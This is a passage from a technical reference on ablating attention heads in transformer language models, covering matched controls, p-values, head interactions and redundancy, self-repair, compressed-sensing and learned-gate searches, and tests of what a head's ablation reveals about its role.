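| Random heads | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Other heads in the same layers | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 |

Each drop is the average of five experiments, each with a different head removed. Removing all five together can have quite a different effect.

The range for the selected heads is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the average might change with other examples. The control ranges instead contain the middle 90% of the 1,000 draws, so they show how much the result depends on which heads are drawn. A negative value means that removing the heads improved copying.

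To turn the comparison into a p-value, Huang counted the draws $k$, out of $B = 1{,}000$, whose average drop was at least as large as that of the selected heads:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

None of the draws reached 0.412 with either control, so $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001. This means that sets of five heads drawn in this way very rarely do as much damage to copying. It is not the probability that the selected heads are unimportant. It is also the smallest value that 1,000 draws can produce, so the selected heads may be more extreme than it indicates.

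The random control is slightly stricter than it looks because its draws can include the five selected heads. If those five average 0.412 nats and all 144 heads average about 0.029, the other 139 average only about 0.015, so the selected heads account for about half of the control's average.

Matching by layer tests whether the selected heads stand out only because most of them are in early layers, where any damage spreads to later layers. Ablating other heads in the same layers did somewhat more damage than ablating random heads (0.051 against 0.029 nats), but far less than ablating the selected ones.

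Matching a control to the selected heads is difficult when the selection is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 heads from a reasoning model to test what it calls receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Because these heads are more common in late layers, the control removed the same number of other heads from each layer. In some late layers, however, more than half of the heads were selected, which left too few for a separate control. For those layers, the control used the least receiver-like heads, some of which were also in the selection. If 60% of a layer's heads are selected, a control of the same size has to share at least 20% of the layer's heads with the selection.

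The number of random sets matters too. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined heads that attend to images in a model that reads images and text. In one test, they forced 100 heads to attend to a chosen part of an image and measured how far the model's answer followed. Twelve selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while single random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84. Two earlier studies had each compared their heads with only one random set. With a spread that wide, a single set could make almost any selection look good or bad.

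Using too few control sets also limits how low the p-value can go. With 20 control sets, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 selections, and their correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so no selection could have passed with 20 control sets. In a second test, which blocked the heads' attention to the image, they used 250 control sets for the two strongest selections. No control set scored as high as the selection it was compared with, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.048.

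*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also compares the damage from removing a few selected heads with the damage from removing every head in the selected layers. If the damage is nearly as great with only the few removed, most of the layers' effect on the skill depends on those heads. If it is much smaller, other heads in those layers matter too. The comparison is less informative when removing every head breaks the model, because the score then falls to its minimum for reasons that have little to do with the skill.

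### Testing other skills

Matched controls show that the selected heads matter more for copying than other heads do, but a carrier must also matter more for copying than for other skills. To test this, Huang subtracted each head's drop on the additions from its drop on copying, then compared the selected heads' average difference with that of random heads.

| Run | Selected heads | Random heads | p |
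|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 examples per task | 0.139 nats | 0.011 nats | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 examples per task | 0.056 nats | not given | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 examples per task | 0.492 nats | 0.023 nats | 0.001 |

In the first run, removing one of the selected heads lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on copying and about 0.273 nats on arithmetic. The drop was larger on copying, but about 77 of the 1,000 random draws had a difference at least as large. That proportion, about 0.077, is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is not enough to conclude that the effect is specific to copying.

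A p-value of 0.078 can mean that a real effect needs more data to show. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run and to reporting it whatever the result. With 500 examples per task, the difference shrank by more than half, and about 273 of the 1,000 random draws matched it. Ablating the selected heads still damaged copying far more than ablating either kind of control, again with $p = 0.001$. So GPT-2 small clearly depends on these heads when it copies, but the evidence that their role is specific to copying is weak. In DistilGPT2, the heads met both conditions.

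The comparison is limited because its off-target task is arithmetic, and GPT-2 small cannot add. A drop in log-probability on that task may reflect general damage to how the model handles numbers or the question format. A one-nat drop from a log-probability of −7.44 is also hard to compare with a one-nat drop from −0.83. An off-target task that the model performs about as well as copying would be a fairer test, but Huang tried only arithmetic.

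Kadir and colleagues chose off-target tasks that resemble the skill more closely. Their models read a record containing a website's name and its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, and had to return one of the two. One off-target task showed the same record but asked for the website's category. Another showed the record and asked what "IP" stands for, and the last had no record and asked for a sum. The drops on these tasks give a selectivity score for each head:

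$$\text{Sel}(h) = \Delta_h(\text{retrieval}) - \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\Delta_h(\text{category}) + \Delta_h(\text{vocabulary}) + \Delta_h(\text{sum})\big)$$

The tasks that use the same record help distinguish a head that retrieves the address from one that responds to any text about websites. If arithmetic were the only comparison task, both heads would look specific to retrieving the address.

An average over several tasks can hide a failure on one of them. Suppose removing a head causes a drop of 1.0 nats on retrieval, 2.4 on the category question and none on the others. Its selectivity for retrieval is the retrieval drop minus the average drop on the other tasks, $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$, although the head matters most for the category question. Reporting the drop on each task separately avoids this problem. Kadir and colleagues kept only heads with positive selectivity. This threshold is lenient on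 its own, since noise would push about half of all heads with no specific effect above zero, but they also required the heads to pass further tests.

### Letting later attention change, or freezing it

After the experimenter zeroes a head, later heads may compute different queries and keys and attend to different positions. Full ablation, which Huang used, allows these changes, so the measured drop includes every consequence of the removal.

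Pattern-preserving ablation prevents later heads from changing where they attend. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe it as two runs on the same text:

1. Run the intact model and record every head's attention weights.
2. Run it again with the chosen head zeroed, and make every other head use its recorded weights.

Removing the head can still affect the value vectors that later heads copy, the MLPs, and the final prediction. The experimenter can reuse the first run for every head in the search, so the method adds only one forward pass per set of examples, but it requires storing all the attention weights.

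The two methods can give very different results on the induction circuit. Suppose the sequence is again A B C A and the previous-token head is zeroed. In full ablation, the key at position 2 no longer contains the information that A came before it, so the induction head finds no match and the model stops predicting B. In pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head uses the recorded weights, so it still attends to position 2, where the value vector still carries B. The prediction barely changes, even though the circuit cannot work without the previous-token head.

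The methods should agree more closely for the induction head itself, because it writes B directly into the final position's residual stream and both methods remove that contribution.

Comparing full ablation with frozen-attention ablation gives information about how a head acts. A large drop with full ablation and a small one with frozen attention suggest that the head mainly helps later heads find the right position. Similar drops suggest that later layers or the final prediction use the head's output as content. If the drop is larger with frozen attention, later heads may have made up for part of the loss under full ablation by shifting their attention.

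Freezing the attention weights also makes the result easier to interpret in models without MLPs. Each layer then only adds and multiplies by constants, so apart from the effect of layer normalisation, zeroing a head only subtracts its contributions from the final logits. This does not hold in models with MLPs, because an MLP can respond nonlinearly to the missing contribution.

Aoyama and Wilcox found that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results in their experiments, which measured how well small models' predictions match human reading times. This may not hold for a skill such as induction, where one head directs another's attention. Full ablation is the appropriate test of whether a model needs a head for a skill, because a pattern-preserving test alone could miss every previous-token head that the skill depends on.

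## Is a skill carried by one head or by several?

When several heads duplicate a skill, a search that removes one head at a time can miss them all.

In Singh and colleagues' two-layer model, all eight second-layer heads learned the induction pattern to some degree. Removing Head 3, the strongest, from the finished model lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, to about 98%. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. When the researchers switched off every second-layer head except Head 3, the model was still right about 98% of the time, and some of the other heads also did well alone.

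Removing one head tests whether the model needs it while all the others are working, whereas keeping only one head in a layer tests what it can do without the layer's other heads. In this model, heads with stronger induction patterns gave higher accuracy when they were the only one kept, but accuracy was nearly the same whichever head was removed. Singh and colleagues warn that researchers who only remove components may wrongly conclude that a component does not perform a function.

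Head 3 can do nearly the whole task, but it barely meets the definition of a carrier. In such cases, researchers have to apply the definition to a group of heads.

### Comparing single and joint removals

Removing heads one at a time can greatly understate their importance to a skill, as shown by the 51-million-parameter model from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that retrieves secret codes. The table gives the accuracy of the seed-42 model at step 4,000.

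| Layer-0 heads removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – |
| L0H3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| L0H6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| L0H14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| L0H15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four of these | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 0.714 |

Removing the four heads one at a time produced accuracy drops that add up to 0.366, about half of the 0.692 drop from removing them together. Removing L0H3 alone left accuracy at 0.831, the same as removing a random set of layer-0 heads, so L0H3 looks unimportant by itself. The joint removal shows that the group matters, but not that every head in it does. Testing L0H3 would require removing the other three heads and checking whether removing L0H3 as well lowered accuracy further.

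Removing a single head tests whether the model needs that head, so the study's single removals do not support its conclusion that none of the four heads is sufficient. Testing whether one head is sufficient would require keeping it and removing the other three.

For two heads, the interaction is the joint drop minus the two single drops:

$$I_{12} = \Delta_{\{1,2\}}(s) - \Delta_1(s) - \Delta_2(s)$$

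The invented two-head model from the start of this reference shows what its sign can mean.

| Arrangement | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Split between questions | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Duplicated | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Split within each question | 200 | 100 | −100 |

The interaction is positive when either head can do the work of the other, and negative when the model needs both at once.

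Both signs occur in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, the task of naming John as the person Mary gave the apple to. Early heads detect that "Mary" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) tested 36 pairs, each consisting of an S-inhibition head and a head that feeds it. In every pair, each head had less effect once the other was removed, as expected when one depends on the other's output.

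*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured the redundant and cooperative parts of the interaction separately for ten heads of the same circuit. Induction heads and S-inhibition heads cooperated most strongly. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads were the most redundant, which suggests that either kind can signal that a name has been repeated. Three heads, L4H11, L9H9 and L10H0, showed almost no effect when tested alone but contributed clearly in pairs.

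A positive interaction can also come from the choice of score. If four heads each add 1 to the right answer's logit, and the answer wins with any total above 1.5, the heads look like duplicates when measured in accuracy, even though their interaction in logits is zero. The accuracies for the code-retrieval model fit either explanation.

Some papers use "redundancy" for the opposite case, in which removing heads together does less harm than the sum of removing each alone. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. For two first-layer heads, the single drops in logit difference added up to 2.244, but the joint drop was only 0.732. The paper calls these heads redundant and notes that they are very similar. But at least one of the single drops must have been 1.122 or more, so removing both heads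 did less harm than removing one of them. Duplicates would not behave this way. More likely, one head's output pushes the model toward the wrong answer when the other's is missing.

The number of heads a model relies on can also change during training. In the 14-million-parameter model from *Start Making Sense(s)*, disabling two heads together at step 2,000 did much more damage than disabling either one alone. By the last checkpoints, disabling one of them did nearly as much damage as disabling both.

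### Duplicates and self-repair

A model's score may stay the same after a head is removed for two reasons. Training may have produced duplicate heads that write the same useful signal with or without the removed head. Or later components may compensate for the missing contribution by changing their output, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, without any change to the weights.

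The architecture sometimes shows whether other heads already duplicated a removed head's skill or changed their behavior in response to its removal. Heads in the same layer cannot respond to one another's removal. The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied were all in the last layer, with no MLP after them, so duplication must account for nearly all of their ability to replace Head 3. The duplicates formed without dropout, a training technique that encourages duplication.

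In deeper models, an experimenter can measure self-repair by removing the head in two separate runs. In the first, the experimenter fixes the outputs of all later components at their values in the intact model, so the drop is the head's direct effect, $D_h$. In the second, the later components recompute their outputs without the head, which gives the usual drop, $\Delta_h$. The amount of self-repair is $D_h - \Delta_h$.

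Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, trace the history of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a part that has been removed. In 2022, Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the circuit for indirect object identification and found that when they removed its name-mover heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to promote the right name. McGrath and colleagues (2023) saw whole layers compensate in a version of the language model Chinchilla and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed self-repair partly to layer normalisation and partly to a few late neurons that normally oppose the removed head. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have one explanation.

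Ahmad and colleagues propose that some later components always subtract part of what an earlier component writes. Removing the earlier component would then also remove the subtraction, so the later component would seem to compensate even though it follows the same rule as before.

In an invented example, a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit, a later component subtracts half of whatever the head wrote, and the rest of the model adds 1. With the head intact, the total is $3 - 1.5 + 1 = 2.5$. With the head zeroed, it is 1. The head's direct effect is 3, but the drop is only 1.5 because the later component "repairs" half of the direct effect. The drop still correctly measures how much the head changed the final logit. It is misleading only if an experimenter takes it to be the amount the head wrote.

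To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues varied an earlier component's signal in steps instead of deleting it. They worked with four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons that together accounted for more than half of the verdict, and changed their signal by a factor $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is intact, at 0 it is neutral, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict and fitted a straight line:

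$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component that opposes the signal has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. If a backup switched on only when the signal was lost, its response would stay flat and then jump.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at other values between −1 and 1 fairly well. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

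The evidence favours a steady opposing influence over a switch, at least for these components. It comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, and more from neurons than from heads. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may differ among other components.

The evidence in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) is more mixed. The study removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia 410M, one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less. By the tenth removal, the suppression was almost gone. The study then left the retrieval heads in place and removed their output only from the direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded or became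 slightly weaker. The backup response therefore seems to need changes elsewhere in the model as well.

Researchers also disagree about the backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed the main name movers and found that the contribution of the known backup heads rose to 1.68, compared with 0.39 for the remaining heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that four backup heads resembling name movers each had about the same effect whether or not the main name movers were present. Both results could be true if other backup heads produce most of the response. Labeling a head a backup therefore doesn't show that it responds when other heads are removed.

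Some skills show no sign of a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, removed each circuit, and ran the same search on what was left. The new circuits performed at close to zero. The study notes that a backup spread over many more components could have escaped the search.

### Choosing heads to remove together

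Removing heads in groups can reveal duplicates, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 17 million groups of four.

Experimenters can narrow the search for the heads that carry a skill by looking for heads whose weights connect closely. Wang sorted the heads of GPT-2 small into five communities according to how strongly one head's output aligns with what another reads. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the strongest induction heads. Replacing the outputs of those five with averages removed 60.8% of the model's gain from repetition, and replacing the outputs of the whole community removed 94.7%. Replacing the outputs of random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community removed a median of 1.9%.

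Wang found that the other 25 heads had almost no effect individually and concluded that they contribute redundantly to induction. The experiment does not show whether these heads copy tokens themselves or supply information that the induction heads need.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the main heads first, then tests which further removal adds the most damage. This can find a backup head that looks useless in the intact model, but the experimenter must already know which heads are the main ones.

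A greedy search needs no such knowledge. It tests every head, removes the one whose loss does the most damage, and repeats with the remaining heads. Choosing five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B this way takes 5,120 evaluations. The search can detect a partial duplicate once the other copy has been removed, but removing either of two perfect duplicates alone has no effect, so the search generally passes over both.

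### Random masks and sparse recovery

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reduces the number of evaluations by removing many heads at once. Compressed sensing reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of them are close to zero. Here, each number is the effect of removing one head.

1. Draw $M$ random masks, each a list of heads to remove. Balance them so that every head appears in about the same number of masks.
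2. For each mask, zero the listed heads and record the model's accuracy $y_i$ on a sample of questions.
3. Estimate the effect of each head with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets small effects to zero.
4. Select the heads with the most negative estimates, usually five, and remove them together on the full test set.

The regression finds the effects $\hat{x}$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

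The entry $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if mask $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_0$ is the estimated accuracy with all heads in place. The $\lambda$ term penalises every nonzero effect. If accuracy is about 30 points lower whenever a mask removes a certain head, and no other head explains the difference, that head's estimated effect will be close to −30.

According to the theory, the number of measurements needed to find $k$ important heads among $N$ grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$, much more slowly than $N$. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the five heads found with 100 masks lowered accuracy on the GSM8K word problems by 48.4 points. The drop was 47.9 points for the five found by testing each of the 1,024 heads once, and 55.4 points for the five found by the greedy search.

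The saving depends on only a few heads mattering and on the effect of removing several heads being roughly the sum of their single effects. The second assumption fails when heads duplicate each other. In the mathematics search on Llama 3.1 8B, each mask removed about 2% of the heads, so 100 masks removed any given head about twice. If heads were chosen independently, the chance that at least one mask removed both heads of a given pair was only about 4%. The method therefore misses most of the duplicates that single removals miss.

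Larger masks would remove more pairs of heads, but they also do so much general damage that individual effects become hard to detect. ProxySPEX, a related method, estimates the interactions between heads directly. In a test on mathematics, it used 500 evaluations on 96 heads in three layers and found a set of heads whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points. The simpler method searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and found a set that lowered it by 41.1 points. Modelling interactions therefore helped only slightly on this task, at least with a limited number of evaluations.

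The list of top heads is unstable because each head has so few measurements. On average, 100 masks recovered only a third of the five heads that ranked highest in one-by-one testing, and 300 masks recovered just over half.

### Learned gates

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, let training choose which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's result by a gate between 0 and 1, just before the output projection. A gate of 0 is the same as zero-ablation, and a gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged. They froze the model's own weights and trained only the gates, by minimising

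$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first part is the usual loss on the correct text $y$ that follows a prompt $x$. In the second part, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped to stay within limits, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates toward 1 and a negative one toward 0.

Nam and colleagues first trained the gates with $\lambda = 0$. Starting from those gates, they trained one set, $G^+$, with a positive $\lambda$ and another, $G^-$, with a negative $\lambda$. Comparing the two sets shows which heads matter.

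| Role of the head | Gate in $G^+$ | Gate in $G^-$ |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Interfering (harms the task) | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 |

If a head helps the task, its gate stays open even when the penalty pushes it shut. An irrelevant head's gate opens or closes depending on which way the penalty pushes it.

Experimenters can detect duplicate heads by training the gates more than once. When two heads can each do the whole job, the push toward 0 can close one gate without harming predictions, but closing both would harm them. Small random differences might determine which head a run keeps, so the same head can look essential in one run and irrelevant in another. Nam and colleagues trained the gates with ten random seeds for each model and task. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but few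 did so in every run. The researchers conclude that the models contain many small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

They also trained gates to preserve a model's ability to follow written instructions while disabling its ability to infer a task from examples, or the reverse. They then tested the gates on a task left out of gate training. When that task was turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates meant to preserve learning from examples lowered its accuracy from 98% to 92% and reduced instruction-following from 98% to 0%. The opposite gates disabled learning from examples completely, but also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%. The two abilities depend on partly different heads, and how well the gates can separate them varies with the task.

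### How concentrated are skills in large models?

The compressed-sensing study found that five heads can make a large difference to a skill. It tested three Llama and three Qwen models on word problems (GSM8K), programming (MBPP), swearing and rhyming. The table gives the average change in each score, in percentage points, after the researchers removed the five selected heads. For swearing, it instead gives the average change in the number of swear words in the model's replies, relative to the intact model.

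| Model | Heads in total | Word problems | Programming | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | −22.8 | −6.9 | −73.0 | −32.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | −40.8 | −10.4 | −36.0 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | −40.6 | −11.7 | −80.0 | −18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 512 | −31.7 | −49.0 | −21.8 | −17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | −60.5 | −34.9 | −61.2 | −27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | −23.3 | −36.0 | −32.6 | −30.1 |

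The average of four general benchmarks never fell by more than 3.7 points. In the control on Llama 3.1 8B, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on GSM8K, 1.2 on MBPP and 2.7 on HumanEval, another programming test, and raised it by 0.9 on arithmetic. These random heads did not come from the same layers as the selected ones, so the control is weaker than a layer-matched one. The gap between selected and random heads is still very large for mathematics, but the effect is much smaller for programming in the Llama models.

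In one search on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the first selected head lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 50.4%. Removing the other four as well, one at a time, lowered it to 47.8%, 44.7%, 38.9% and 30.1%. That first head, one of 1,024 in the model, accounted for more than half of the total drop. The heads that mattered most overall were L16H21 and L15H13. Earlier research had found that one attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

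The results only loosely support the study's conclusion that larger models concentrate skills more. The larger the Llama model, the more ablation reduced its programming performance, but the largest Qwen model lost less on word problems than either smaller one. Some results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 30 points for swearing.

The table leaves out universal heads, a small set in the first two layers. Several skills depend on these heads, so they do not carry any one skill. Removing one of them, L1H29, from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in programming and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and on one programming test it answered every question with a function that checks for prime numbers.

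In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced accuracy on tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to about 25%, the level of random guessing among four answers. Removing it had the same effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while scores on other general benchmarks stayed close to normal. Since MMLU and the hazardous-knowledge tests use similar multiple-choice questions, the head may handle the format rather than the knowledge.

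Skills appear less concentrated when measured with learned gates, especially in mathematics. The table shows the share of heads that Nam and colleagues classified as helpful, with ranges across four Llama models.

| Skill | Average share | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

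In Llama 3.1 8B, 25.3% of heads, about 259, helped with mathematics in every run. This is consistent with the finding that five heads account for a large drop, because Nam and colleagues scored the probability of a whole written solution, including its English and mathematical notation. A head could therefore help without changing whether the final answer was right. The 25.3% figure also depends on how strongly the penalty pushes gates shut.

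When the researchers in the compressed-sensing study kept the selected heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so the selected heads were far from sufficient. A skill can therefore depend heavily on a few heads and still need many others.

### When no single head is the right unit

Keeping only one head can also give a misleading result. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, trained a one-layer transformer with 16 heads and no MLP to decide whether a sequence contained more 1s than 0s. They fitted a new linear classifier to each head's output to see whether it contained the answer. They then tested each head with the model's own output layer, zeroing all the other heads.

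About half of the heads contained the answer: the new classifier was more than 98% accurate on each of them. But when the researchers kept only one head, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, for all but one of the heads. Three or four heads were enough for a nearly perfect classifier, while the model's own output layer needed most of the 16 to perform well.

Each head failed alone because it favoured one answer on every sequence. In an invented example with two heads, the first adds 5.5 to the lead of "more 1s" when that answer is right and 4.5 when it is wrong. The second adds −4.5 when it is right and −5.5 when it is wrong. The combined lead is therefore 1 when "more 1s" is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the two heads together always answer correctly. Alone, the first head always answers "more 1s" and is right half the time. Zsámboki and colleagues found that the trained model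 used these biases for a second task, marking the end of the sequence after giving its answer.

They describe the heads as a pseudo-ensemble, a group that solves the same problem several times and combines the results. The new classifiers show only that the information is present in each head, but the model seems to combine that information across heads. An average of the heads' separate accuracies, weighted by how strongly the output layer used each head, correlated with the whole model's accuracy at 0.72.

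In other cases, heads perform a function only in combination. Suppose a text contains two numbers from 1 to 4, and each of the ten unordered pairs has its own correct answer. One head attends to the lower number and another to the higher. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the first head raises the scores of the answers for (3,3) and (3,4). It can leave out pairs containing 1 or 2 because it would have attended to those numbers if they were present. The second head raises the scores of the answers for all four pairs whose higher number is 4, so only the answer for (3,4) gets support from both heads.

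With both heads, the model is always right. If either head is missing and the model guesses among the answers still possible, it is right about 37% of the time, assuming all number combinations are equally common. Neither head identifies the pair alone, so that skill can't properly be assigned to one of them.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for functions spread across heads in an 18-layer Anthropic language model. They trained a second network to reproduce what an attention layer does, using 100,000 features that each move one kind of information. In the main version, a feature could use any weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns, while in a restricted version it had to use a single head's pattern. To reach the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features were harder to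 interpret.

Functions also appear to extend across layers. A network trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two networks trained on the layers separately. Induction fit the usual picture of specialized heads more closely, since its features relied mainly on the known induction heads.

Jermyn and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. A feature that can combine several heads is also more flexible than one tied to a single head, so it should have some advantage even if most functions were each carried by one head. The size of the gap and the poorer features in the restricted version make it more likely that many functions are spread over several heads.

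## What does a drop in performance show about the head?

If removing a head lowers the score on a skill, and removing matched heads does not, the model needs that head for the skill. The drop alone does not show what the head does. The head may compute part of the answer, supply an input to another head, keep the context in a form that later layers can use, or support the model in general.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization (2025)* gives an example of heads that compute. Its models were given sums whose answers were one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and had to continue the pattern. A group of heads wrote the "+1" step into the residual stream at the equals sign. The researchers measured how each head's contribution changed the logits of the ten digits for each starting digit. Each head contributed a different part of the step, and together they favoured the digit one higher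 than the starting digit.

A previous-token head supplies an input. Induction fails without it, but it never copies the predicted token to the output.

In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke found that zeroing head L25H12 in Mistral 7B lowered the log-probability of correct answers to date questions by 0.453 nats. Restoring the head's output only while the model read the question fully reversed the drop. But inserting its output from a question with the opposite meaning had almost no effect on the answer. The head seems to help the model process the prompt, perhaps by keeping the context intact, without determining which operation the model performs.

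Another Mistral head, L0H29, gives general support. Zeroing it reduced performance on arithmetic by 0.877 nats, by far the largest drop among the five heads selected for that skill. But performance dropped almost exactly as much on one of the other kinds of question, so an experimenter who tested only arithmetic would have mistaken L0H29 for an arithmetic head.

### Four tests on three models

Quirke ran four tests to separate such roles, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The tests used 25 questions from each of five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. A sixth family of 25 factual questions served as a comparison.

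1. **Necessity.** Zero a head at every position and measure the fall in the correct answer's log-probability. Subtract the largest fall in any other family.
2. **Decodability.** Train a simple classifier to identify the family or operation from the head's output.
3. **Same-prompt repair.** Zero the head, then put its original output back at some positions in the same prompt. If zeroing costs $D$ nats and $D'$ nats of damage remain after the repair, the share repaired is $(D - D')/D$.
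4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Insert the head's output from one prompt into a prompt that asks for a different operation, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal clearly harmed performance on the target family most. Classifiers then identified the family from the outputs of such sets with 76% to 93% accuracy. This accuracy is weak evidence about the heads' roles, because random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Information about the question is available in many parts of the model, including heads it hardly needs to answer the question.

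Qwen's time arithmetic is an example of how a head can pass the other tests but fail the last. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for any other family. For the leading head, L0H0, restoring its output at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing it, while restoring it at answer positions repaired only 6%. The model therefore depends on L0H0 mainly while processing the question.

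If L0H0's output carried the instruction to add, moving it into a subtraction prompt should push the model toward addition. For example, if the source prompt asks for the time three hours after 6:00 and the target prompt asks for the time three hours before, the transfer should make 9:00 more likely and 3:00 less likely. When Quirke moved L0H0's output from addition to subtraction prompts, the source prompt's answer gained 1.209 nats. But it gained more, 1.338 nats, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation and differed in other ways. Impossible answers also became more likely.

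The head's output therefore carries broad information about the source prompt, with no sign of a separate instruction to perform addition. A head in the first layer receives only token embeddings, so its output may largely reflect which words and numbers the prompt contains.

Other heads that the models needed while reading the prompt also failed to transfer an operation.

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in the source answer after transfer (nats) |
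|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209, below the control |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126, with similar effects in the control |

A repair above 1 means that the score ended slightly higher than in the intact model.

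Restoring the output of L23H12, the most important arithmetic head in Qwen, at answer positions repaired all the damage from removing it, while restoring it at prompt positions repaired almost none. The head seems to raise the probability of the right answer once the model is producing it. On a larger set of 120 arithmetic questions, removing the head turned 11 right answers into wrong ones (9.2% of the questions), but it did about as much harm to other questions, mostly ones about time. A head that looks specific to arithmetic when the experimenter measures log-probability may therefore not look specific when the experimenter scores complete answers.

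A failed transfer means little if the method cannot detect a successful one. Quirke checked this by injecting a vector known to represent a task into Qwen. The injection raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The head transfers in the table resemble the second case, since the target prompt still stated its own operation.

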